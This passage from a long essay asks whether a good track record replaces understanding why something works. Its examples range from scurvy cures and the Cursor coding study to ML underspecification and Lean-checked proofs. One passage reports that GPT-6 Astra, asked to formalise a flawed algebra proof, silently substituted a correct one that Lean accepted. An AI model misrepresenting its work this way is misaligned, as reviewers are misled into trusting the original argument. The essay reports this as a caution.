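outputs. At 20 code changes a week and a delay of six weeks, that is 120 changes. If AI raises the rate to 200 a week, it is 1,200. Suppose one change in 50 has the same fault. The slower team has two or three bad changes to find, and the faster team has 24, somewhere among 1,200. To get back to 120, the faster team would have to learn of failures in about four days.

AI can raise *r* without changing *L*, which often depends on customers or the calendar. The building supplies company's accountant checked the figures once a quarter, so the company had wrongly claimed £18,000 before anybody noticed the script's first mistake. With ten times as many invoices, the same error rate and the same quarterly check, it would have wrongly claimed £180,000.

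Steady growth makes a product's record look better than it is. If total sales double every month and a fault takes six months to appear, only one unit in 64 is old enough to have shown it. Customers haven't reported the fault in the other 98% because those units are too new.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of the AI coding tool Cursor, shows how much the length of a test can matter. The researchers compared 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers had added Cursor's configuration files, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. Because they measured how each group changed over time, anything that affected both equally should cancel out.

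In the first month after adopting Cursor, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They also made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes) that month and 14.5% more the next, but after that there was no significant gain in speed. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both stayed up. A manager who judged Cursor a huge success after one month would have found ordinary speed and messier code after six.

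The evidence that the mess caused the slowdown is weaker. He and colleagues found that projects slow down as their code becomes more complex, but they estimate that complexity would have had to rise roughly threefold to cancel out Cursor's benefit, and it rose by much less. They think many developers probably tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and stopped using it. Consistent with this, the gain in speed lasted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code, although the code was about 9% more complex even after the researchers allowed for its size.

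The study also covers tools from 2024 and 2025, used by open-source volunteers who can stop using a tool at any time. Newer models may do less harm, given Kadam's finding on maintainability. He and colleagues also say that complexity scores, which were designed for code written by people, may not fairly measure code that machines will maintain.

The complexity could be seen in less than six months, however. The researchers measured it month by month with a program that reads the code without running it. This is a form of inspection, and a team that used such a program every week could have seen the problem growing while the speed figures still looked excellent. Inspection can therefore be useful for reducing *L*, even to somebody who cares only about results.

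### When the AI is switched off

Some delayed failures happen outside the product. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The AI might work well while doctors who rely on it become worse at finding adenomas without it. Results from procedures that use the AI would never show this decline.

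*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked for such an effect at four centres in Poland. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about 6 more patients in every 100 after AI was introduced.

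The patients may not have been similar, since nobody assigned them at random, and six months in one country leaves room for seasonal differences. A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted patients in whom a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a convenient stand-in for adenomas.

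| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the figures are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp between a 24% fall and a 12% rise, a range that overlaps with the Polish estimate. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the AI altogether and may have had time to readjust, while the Polish centres were still using it for other patients. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but nobody has confirmed it yet, and three months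 of data were unlikely to settle the question.

It takes much longer to learn whether a tool prevents deaths, the result patients care about most. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI-assisted colonoscopy, reports that AI reliably helps doctors find more adenomas, especially very small ones, but that no long-term studies show whether this reduces deaths from bowel cancer. The AI also leads doctors to remove 39% more polyps of a mostly harmless kind. Hospitals that adopt it today are relying on adenoma detection as a surrogate for preventing deaths. The heart doctors of the 1980s relied on a surrogate too, but the hospitals have much better reasons for trusting theirs.

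### Good ideas that start badly

A short test can also reject something that deserves more time. In 1543 Copernicus published a theory that put the Sun, rather than the Earth, at the centre of the planets' orbits. Patel notes in the introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with Tao, that this theory was less accurate than the Earth-centred theory Ptolemy had worked out in the second century. An astronomer who judged the two by their predictions in 1550 would have kept Ptolemy's.

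Tao tells the rest of the story in the interview. Copernicus had assumed that the orbits were perfect circles. Johannes Kepler at first tried to explain their sizes with a beautiful theory about cubes and other regular solids, but it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by about 10%. Brahe's measurements were ten times more precise than any before, and after years of work on them, Kepler found that the orbits were ellipses. He published this in 1609, but Isaac Newton didn't explain why until 1687.

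Patel concludes that it can take decades or longer to verify a correct idea, and that in the meantime it survives on judgement that nobody knows how to put into words. That is true of the Sun-centred theory, but it is a poor reason to ignore bad results. Copernicus's predictions were worse partly because his circles were wrong. The errors people noticed were real, but people could not tell from them which part of the theory to blame. Kepler's regular solids were also an attractive idea that failed its first test, and he was right to give them up.

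Present results are usually the best guide to what people should rely on today, but a much weaker guide to what they should stop investigating, because an old method may have had centuries of adjustment and a new one almost none. In 1550, for example, a navigator could sensibly have used Ptolemy's tables while an astronomer went on working with Copernicus's idea. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when someone compares a new tool with a familiar one in the first week of using it.

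### What waiting costs

Long tests also harm people when they delay safer technology. If regulators had insisted on 275 million death-free miles before allowing driverless taxis, Waymo's cars could not have driven their 271 million miles as they did. Human drivers, crashing at their usual rate, would have had about 840 more injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

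That model supports early release only if the cars are slightly safer, which nobody could know from a short record. But a company can release a product gradually. By the rule of three, after *n* uses without a failure, the next *n* uses should bring no more than about three failures, with 95% confidence. A company that never more than doubles its total mileage therefore risks up to about three deaths at each stage, while one that goes from a million miles without a death to a billion risks up to 3,000. Waymo expanded in stages, opening its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023.

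Doubling limits rare failures but not delayed ones. To catch those, a company also has to leave enough time between stages, especially if a failure would be hard to undo.

No amount of time settles the question. James's "in the long run" has no end date, and a drug that has been safe for thirty years could still do harm in the thirty-first. The objector can fairly complain that critics could say "you haven't waited long enough" about any product, however old. Critics can make the demand for more time reasonable by naming the failure they are worried about. A sudden allergic reaction to a pill should show up within days, and a mistake in a tax return by the end of the quarter. To show that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer deaths, researchers will have to follow patients for many years. They know this because they understand how the disease works, including how slowly an adenoma becomes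 a cancer.

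## What does success leave unknown about why a thing works?

Researchers who use the biology of bowel cancer to decide how long to follow patients are forecasting from what they understand. The objector says that inspection is useful only for forecasting. Even if that is right, the forecast's value depends on how closely the next use resembles past uses, and people can have a long record without knowing which similarities matter. Economists have argued about this since the 1950s, because much of their theory starts from assumptions that almost everyone agrees are false.

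### Friedman on false assumptions

The textbook theory of the firm assumes that a business raises its output until making one more unit would cost as much as the unit brings in. Economists who asked businessmen how they made decisions found that many did not do this. Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), replied that these surveys were irrelevant. He argued that a theory exists to predict things people have not yet observed, so the only relevant test is whether its predictions come true.

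Friedman starts with the formula for how far a body falls in *t* seconds, *s* = ½*gt*². Physicists derive it for a vacuum, but air at sea level presses on every square inch with about 15 pounds of force. Friedman thinks it is foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero. The formula is very accurate for a solid ball dropped from a roof and very inaccurate for a feather, and people learn where it works by dropping things. They accept the formula "because it works, not because we live in an approximate vacuum".

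He also imagines predicting an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves equations for the paths of the balls. The player doesn't solve them, but the predictions would be excellent, because someone who didn't hit the ball roughly where the equations require would not be an expert. Similarly, firms that stray far from the most profitable course tend to lose money and close, so the survivors behave as if they had calculated it.

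Friedman adds that a hypothesis must include the circumstances in which it works. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a new case falls within them. A ball dropped from 30,000 feet stops accelerating well before it lands, although the simple formula for falling bodies predicts constant acceleration. Someone who knew why a feather falls slowly could have predicted this without testing it. Friedman accepts that a more general theory allows such calculations, and that it came largely from attempts to explain the simple formula's errors.

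The economist Herbert Simon replied in 1963 that nobody had checked the theory's most important prediction, that firms earn the largest possible profit. To check it, an economist would have to know what that profit is, and economists are no better placed to find out than the firm. So the theory needs support from evidence about how businessmen decide, which Friedman had set aside. Simon thought false assumptions were tolerable only where real conditions come close to them. Measuring how far conditions are from the assumptions therefore helps predict where a theory will fail.

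### What a road test leaves out

In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts for the sake of argument that economists want only correct predictions about a limited class of events from a theory. He then shows that Friedman's conclusion, that the only test of a theory is whether it predicts those events correctly, still doesn't follow. A good used car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably. If the same reasoning held for cars, the only test of a used car would be whether it drives that way, and nothing a mechanic found in the engine could matter. Hausman rejects this because a buyer who believed it could easily be sold a bad car.

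What makes a car good is a separate question from how a buyer can tell whether it is good, and it is a mistake to confuse them. A buyer who could easily drive the car through its whole future before buying it would have no reason to inspect the engine. But a road test covers only a small sample of that future, so inspecting the engine provides further evidence about the rest.

The sample could be inadequate because it is too short or of the wrong kind, and Hausman's reply is much stronger in the second case. A buyer who will use the car only on the roads where she tested it can learn more by driving further. Looking at the engine may be quicker, but it only replaces more driving. Hausman accepts that a friend's old Mustang needs less examination after seven years without trouble.

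More miles of the same kind don't help if the coming conditions are different. Suppose the buyer tests the car in summer and doesn't know whether the radiator contains antifreeze (*A*) or plain water (*B*). By Bayes' rule, the record *R* changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(B \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

In mild weather the car runs equally well with either, so *R* is equally likely under both and the middle fraction is 1. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, she will still think so after 10,000 miles. A mechanic can check in a minute which one the car has. Otherwise she will find out at the first hard frost, which will ruin the engine if the car has the wrong one.

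The mechanic's answer is useful only if there will be a frost. Hausman makes the same concession about a broken air conditioner, which doesn't matter to somebody driving in Alaska. Hausman's reply therefore fully succeeds only when the future differs from the test in a way that makes the hidden fact matter. An old car meets that condition more often than its owner might expect, because its parts keep wearing after she tests it. Theories and programs don't wear out, but Hausman points out that they can still fail suddenly when people don't know the conditions under which they work.

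### The cure for scurvy

In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy had an excellent record with a treatment for scurvy, but misunderstood why it worked and changed it. Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C and takes four to eight months to develop on a poor diet. The gums swell and blacken, old wounds hurt again, and untreated patients die. On long voyages it killed more sailors than anything else.

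In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy, gave them the same basic diet and divided them into pairs, each with a different remedy. One pair received two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. Two other pairs took acids. Lind reported in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753) that vinegar made no remarkable difference. Gargling with elixir of vitriol, which is mostly dilute sulphuric acid, cleaned the patients' mouths, but swallowing it did not help their other symptoms. Lind already had a low opinion of the elixir, because the year before he had seen a marine called Walsh develop scurvy after taking it for three weeks.

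The Navy made lemon juice a regular ration in 1795, and it worked very well. *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*, by the nutrition scientist Harriette Chick, reports that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 and two between 1806 and 1810.

Lemons cure scurvy because they contain vitamin C, but many people thought it was because they were acidic. The naval physician Thomas Trotter seemed to have proved the acid theory in 1800, when he reported curing scurvy with crystals of citric acid. In *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, he says that the crystals worked as well as the freshest fruit, even though the patients were still eating salt meat. A ship's surgeon told him that men on the crystals had returned to duty while milder cases on ordinary lemon juice were still ill. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so Trotter was probably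 wrong about what had cured the patients. He found it strange that the acid kept its power after a chemist had boiled it, combined it with lime and separated it again, but wrote that "here all conjecture must stop".

Around 1860 the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Historians disagree about the acid theory's role. The BBC's *James Lind* says the theory led the Admiralty to try limes, which were cheaper. Chick attributes the trouble to the name "lime juice", which people used for both fruits. The blog Idle Words (2010) gives what seems the most likely explanation, that the Navy mainly wanted to buy from British colonies and the acid theory made the change look harmless or even an improvement, because limes are more acidic.

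Chick and Smith (1918), in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*, later fed animals fresh lime and lemon juice and found that the lime juice was only about a quarter as potent against scurvy. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily dose of lime juice and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. The preserved lime juice that sailors drank was useless because it had stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and both air and copper destroy vitamin C.

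For about fifteen years hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages so short that most sailors were ashore before scurvy could develop, with or without juice. In 1875 George Nares set out for the North Pole with plenty of lime juice, and within five weeks half the men in his sledging party had scurvy. An expedition supplied with lemon juice had spent two years in the Arctic in the early 1850s with very little scurvy. An official inquiry could not explain the difference. About forty years later somebody went through the Admiralty's records and found that the two expeditions had carried juice from different fruits.

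By then many doctors had stopped believing that citrus worked against scurvy. On an Arctic expedition in the 1890s, men who ate fresh bear meat and took no lime juice stayed healthy, while those who ate preserved meat with a daily dose of lime juice fell ill and two of them died. The expedition's doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, concluded that scurvy was a kind of poisoning caused by tainted meat. Less than a century earlier, acid had been thought to cure scurvy, but the bacteriologist Almroth Wright now blamed the disease on too much acid in the diet, according to *Scurvy among the Troops* (1900).

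Robert Falcon Scott took Koettlitz to the Antarctic in 1901. When scurvy broke out there, fresh seal meat and home-grown watercress cured it. Scott thought the seal meat had worked because it was untainted, so for his long journey south he had it boiled repeatedly to make it light enough to carry. The boiling destroyed the vitamin, and all three men on the journey developed scurvy. Like the Navy, Scott had a remedy that worked but a false belief about why, which led him to make a harmful change that he thought was safe.

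Feeding experiments eventually resolved this. Norwegian researchers found in 1907 that guinea pigs develop something like scurvy on a diet of grain, which gave scientists a quick way to compare foods. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) reports that doctors generally accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, though a few did not accept it until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932.

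Much of the history of scurvy supports the pragmatist objection. Lind found the cure without any theory of the disease, by what the James Lind Library calls "controlled empiricism". Chick showed that limes were inferior to lemons before anyone knew what the vitamin was. A purchasing officer who had no opinions about scurvy but insisted on the same lemons would have protected the sailors better than one who believed that acid was the cure.

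But the Navy would eventually have to change something, and somebody would then have to decide which changes were safe. The years of success with lemon juice could not help with that decision, because they were just as likely if the acid had been what prevented scurvy. Lind's results with vinegar and vitriol could help, and they had been in print for more than a century. To use them, the Admiralty needed somebody to ask why lemons worked and to notice that two other acids had not, which required no knowledge of chemistry.

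### Which cases does the record cover?

The Admiralty treated "lime juice" as one product with one good record. Philosophers have run into a similar difficulty with reliabilism, the theory behind the espresso machine example. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gives the classic statement: a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a tree outside the window, even if they have never heard of a retina. This suits the objector because a good success rate takes the place of reasons.

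Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the example of Norman, who has reliable clairvoyant powers but no evidence that he has them. Through these powers, Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Most people feel that he isn't justified in believing it. The example is awkward for Goldman but much less so for the pragmatist, who usually knows something about the track record. A doctor who has read a drug's trial and prescribes it without knowing how it works is in a far better position than Norman.

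The generality problem is harder to avoid. In a 1998 paper, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman describe a man called Smith who looks out of his window on a sunny day and sees a maple tree nearby. We can describe what he did as using his eyes, using his eyes in good light, or recognising a tree by the shape of its leaves. Each description picks out a different class of cases with a different success rate. Goldman's theory needs one rate but gives no rule for choosing among them. A very broad class lumps a clear view at noon together with a glimpse at dusk. A class so narrow that it contains only this one belief has a success rate of 100% if Smith is right and 0% if he is wrong, so we can't know the rate without already knowing whether he is right.

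Suppose that the 20 invoices the building supplies company's script misfiled in March were the only ones from overseas. The script's success rate was then correctly recorded as 98% for all invoices, 100% for British ones and 0% for foreign ones. If the company starts buying abroad and 400 of next month's 1,000 invoices come from overseas, the script will get 60% right. To predict this, the office manager needed the separate rates for British and foreign invoices, not the overall rate of 98%.

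James Beebe suggested in 2004 that the right class is the broadest one that no further relevant fact would divide into parts with different success rates. "Invoices" is too broad because success rates differ by the supplier's country, but "British invoices" meets the condition as far as anyone at the company knows. Beebe's condition closely resembles the objector's equation, $P(S \mid R, I) = P(S \mid R)$, since both require that further information not change the probability of success.

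It is a good account of what people need, but they can't tell from it when they have it. People can find a division in a record only if they think to look for it. The Admiralty's files listed which fruit each expedition had carried, but for decades nobody sorted the cases by fruit. Often the quickest way to learn which facts to sort by is to look at how the thing works, as it would be with the script.

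### Models that tie on the test

Machine learning has a version of the same problem, which researchers can demonstrate by building the same system many times. Developers usually judge a model on a *held-out test*, a set of examples kept back during training. These normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so the test is like driving a car around the same few streets. The blog post *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (bcmullins, 2020) applies Hausman's argument here. Two kinds of formula may fit the data equally well, but just beyond the data one may grow without limit while the other stays level. Someone who knows which kind the model uses can predict what it will do there.

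Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named the problem *underspecification* in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They introduced it with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

$$e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$$

where *β* is the number of people each infected person infects per day and *γ* is the rate at which infected people recover. The early case numbers reveal only the difference between the two. With invented figures for a town of 100,000 people:

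| | First disease | Second disease |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per infected person per day (*β*) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Recovery rate per day (*γ*) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Early growth rate per day (*β* − *γ*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People infected at the peak | about 30,000 | about 6,300 |

In both epidemics, cases double every three and a half days at first. A forecaster could match the case counts from the first weeks perfectly and still be wrong about the peak by a factor of almost five, and more data from those weeks would hardly help. People stay infected for ten days on average with the first disease and two and a half with the second, so a doctor who followed a few patients could tell the forecaster which epidemic the town had.

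D'Amour and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. The copies scored almost identically on held-out tests, but their performance differed noticeably under new conditions. For example, copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs varied more in accuracy when the pictures came from a type of camera not used for the training pictures.

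Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen got an even starker result when they trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on questions like whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor.

Current models could answer those questions easily, but researchers have since found similar failures on other tasks. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York until it gave almost perfect directions. When they reconstructed the street map implied by its directions, it included streets that do not exist and physically could not exist. When they closed 1% of the real streets, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Socrates' guide, who had only a true opinion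 about the road to Larissa, would have had the same trouble if that road were closed. In a 2025 study, another model learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately, but when Vafa and colleagues adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Both studies used small models trained for the purpose, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

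The usual remedy is to test models under more varied conditions. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such stress tests, and an objector can fairly count this in favour of judging by results. But somebody has to choose the conditions, and there are far more than anyone can try. Inspection can help with that choice, as Vafa and colleagues had good reason to expect trouble with closed streets once they had seen the map.

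### Opaque models in medicine and science

The philosopher Paul Humphreys used the term *epistemic opacity* for cases where the people who must decide cannot follow the steps from input to output in the time they have. Eric Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that opacity in this sense depends partly on how much time and effort it takes to follow the steps, and that other people's minds are often opaque in the same way. A model may be opaque to a doctor on a ward round but much less opaque to a team that studies it for a year.

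Alex London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors should usually prefer an accurate opaque model to a less accurate one they can understand. Medicine already depends on drugs whose mechanisms are unknown, and London adds that medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. Persuasive explanations supported both the heart drugs that killed patients and Scott's boiled seal meat. If an opaque model finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 90, choosing the readable one means missing five more cancers in every 100. London would rather have developers rigorously test a model's accuracy for a stated purpose, and have doctors use it only for that purpose.

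In a well-known case from the 1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it without anyone being able to see them.

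London's principle also correctly rules out this use, since a test of who dies under normal care doesn't test whom to send home. But the difference was obvious because a readable rule contained the word "asthma". A trial would also have revealed it, but only after some of the patients had died.

Explanations can also fail to protect people from a model's bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from case descriptions with chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also supplied an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind its advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. The highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease. Such images may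 also not reflect what a model has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some methods of making them produced nearly the same picture after the researchers had replaced the model's learned values with random numbers.

These results are strong evidence against giving busy people a plausible explanation and expecting them to catch errors, but much weaker evidence against inspection in general. The researchers who found the asthma rule read the model itself, rather than a picture that came with its advice, and knew enough medicine to see that the rule was absurd.

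Eamon Duede gives the objector a further argument from science in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023). Scientists often use an opaque model only to suggest where to look, and then establish the result by other means. In one example, a neural network found an unexpected relationship between two ways of describing knots. Mathematicians used this finding to form a conjecture, which they then proved. Nobody needs to trust the network to accept the theorem, because the proof doesn't depend on it.

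Duede seems right about this, and his argument also covers much of Tao's cancer drug, since the phase 3 trial is independent of the AI. But some independent tests cover more cases than others. A proof covers every knot that fits the theorem's conditions, while a trial covers patients like those who took part, and for anybody else a doctor needs some idea of why the drug works. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* makes a related point about the diabetes drug metformin, whose mechanism is still not fully clear. Metformin came out of a long series of experiments that people carried out with herbs, purified chemicals and animals. Doctors can draw on those experiments when they consider a new use, but a drug that went straight from an AI to a trial might have no such history.

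### When nobody asks for the reasons

Some philosophers and scientists worry that reliable answers will leave fewer people able to give reasons. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that AI answers can be justified in the reliabilist's sense, but distinguishes this from reflective justification, which requires a person to grasp the reasons. As answers become more reliable, people have less incentive to understand them. A society could then have more true beliefs but fewer people who can defend them or apply them to something new. Hila doesn't expect everyone to understand everything, but argues that people who can't assess the reasons should at least keep checking how reliable the source is.

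*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) traces the change to how answers are presented. A search engine returns a list of documents for readers to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer, which can give them "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". The paper's broader claim that language models have no grasp of truth is hard to reconcile with the proofs such models now produce, but the argument about readers doesn't depend on it. If anything, that argument becomes more pressing as the answers improve, because readers then have less reason to check them.

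Both papers offer arguments rather than measurements. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could ask GPT-4 for help did 48% better than other students on mathematics practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The students were still learning the subject, so the result is weak evidence about experts, for whom the colonoscopy studies found mixed results. The experiment does suggest that the loss depends on how people use the tool.

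If a tool will always be there, its users may not need to know why it works. Most people have forgotten how to do long division, and this does them no harm because long division works the same way everywhere. The argument is weaker for medicine, engineering or tax, where conditions change and somebody has to notice that an old answer no longer applies. A few people in each field may be enough for that. But each user saves time by skipping the reasons, while the harm comes later and falls mostly on others. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic model therefore has more reason than any one of its doctors to pay for somebody who can diagnose without it.

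## If the answer is right, does checking the reasoning add anything?

A hospital needs people who can diagnose without its AI model, partly because they are its only way to find out when the model is wrong. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can now check a proof that no person has read, so the field offers the strongest case for the view that results don't need human understanding.

### What a computer check settles

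On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof has about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

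The code is written in Lean, where a proof is a kind of program. One example is the proof that two even numbers add up to an even number. A number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. Given *a* = *j* + *j* and *b* = *k* + *k*, the proof must supply a number that makes *a* + *b* when added to itself, and *j* + *k* does. In Lean, the proof is a short program that takes in *j* and *k* and returns *j* + *k*, along with the algebra showing that this number works. The theorem is the program's *type*, which specifies its inputs and required output. Lean accepts the proof only if the program matches the type.

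A small part of Lean called the kernel does this matching, using a few basic rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

The kernel could still have a bug, and Sundararajan warned in The Indian Express that somebody might exploit one to get invalid reasoning accepted. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, since two versions are unlikely to share a bug (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). The maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, ran several checkers on Alpöge's proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

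A proof could also pass by including its conclusion as a hidden assumption. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, documented the checks that rule this out. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

Lean checked every step of the proof, which settles whether the theorem is true. Nobody had to understand the proof first, and the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt wrote at the time that nobody yet did. The objector can fairly use this case against anyone who demands understanding. It is a weaker argument against inspection, because Lean's check was about as thorough as inspection gets, though it does show that a person need not do the inspecting.

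### Is it the right theorem?

Lean checks that a proof proves its statement, but not that the statement and its definitions are the ones people wanted. Leo de Moura expects humans to keep doing that second check, The Stanford Daily reported.

The Riemann hypothesis is a fairly easy case, because its formal statement is short. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version says that for every complex number *s*,

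$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

A mathematician can check that line in a minute, except for the symbol ζ. The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which converges only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to other values of *s* by a different method. In Lean, every expression has a value, and by convention an infinite sum that doesn't converge equals 0. If someone carelessly defined ζ as the plain sum everywhere, the formal ζ would be 0 at *s* = 0.3, and a short, valid Lean proof would "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis.

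David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had avoided such mistakes before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how they added the theory of the zeta function and its relatives to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Because the statement came first, nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. According to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026), two independent tools later confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

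Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about primes. The proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong. Dewey would have approved of this test by consequences, but choosing Dirichlet's theorem for it required knowing what the definitions were for.

Other parts of mathematics are less well prepared. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told the Stanford meeting that the existing formal libraries have many gaps, and that people need to stop AI from formalising definitions incorrectly. Reservoir's collection *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* marks its statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, as incomplete and not a valid target, so even a flawless proof of that statement would leave the conjecture open.

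### When the paper and the code differ

Many AI results now come as both a paper for people and Lean code for the computer, and the code can be right while the paper is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school algebra problem that asks for a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean. The model returned a proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who saw only that the code had passed might think the original argument was sound.

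Bastounis and colleagues found more technical mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof, released in September 2026, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function's derivatives up to order *m* using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues object that the code gives no assurance about the paper, though they accept that it establishes the main theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong.

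This makes no difference to someone who only wants the theorem. But a mathematician who uses the lemma for another problem relies on something Lean has not checked. The objector could tell her to use the Lean version instead, which is good advice if her problem allows for the extra derivative.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result concerns the worst possible texts, so it doesn't show how often AI mistranslates an ordinary paper.

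Authors can reduce the confusion by stating what the code covers. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) explains that its code verifies the three main theorems but not every intermediate estimate, and lists the places where the formal proof proceeds differently from the written one. In some places, the formal work had exposed an error or a missing condition in the written argument, which the authors then corrected. Lean therefore helped improve the explanation as well as confirm the result.

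### Understanding as a separate good

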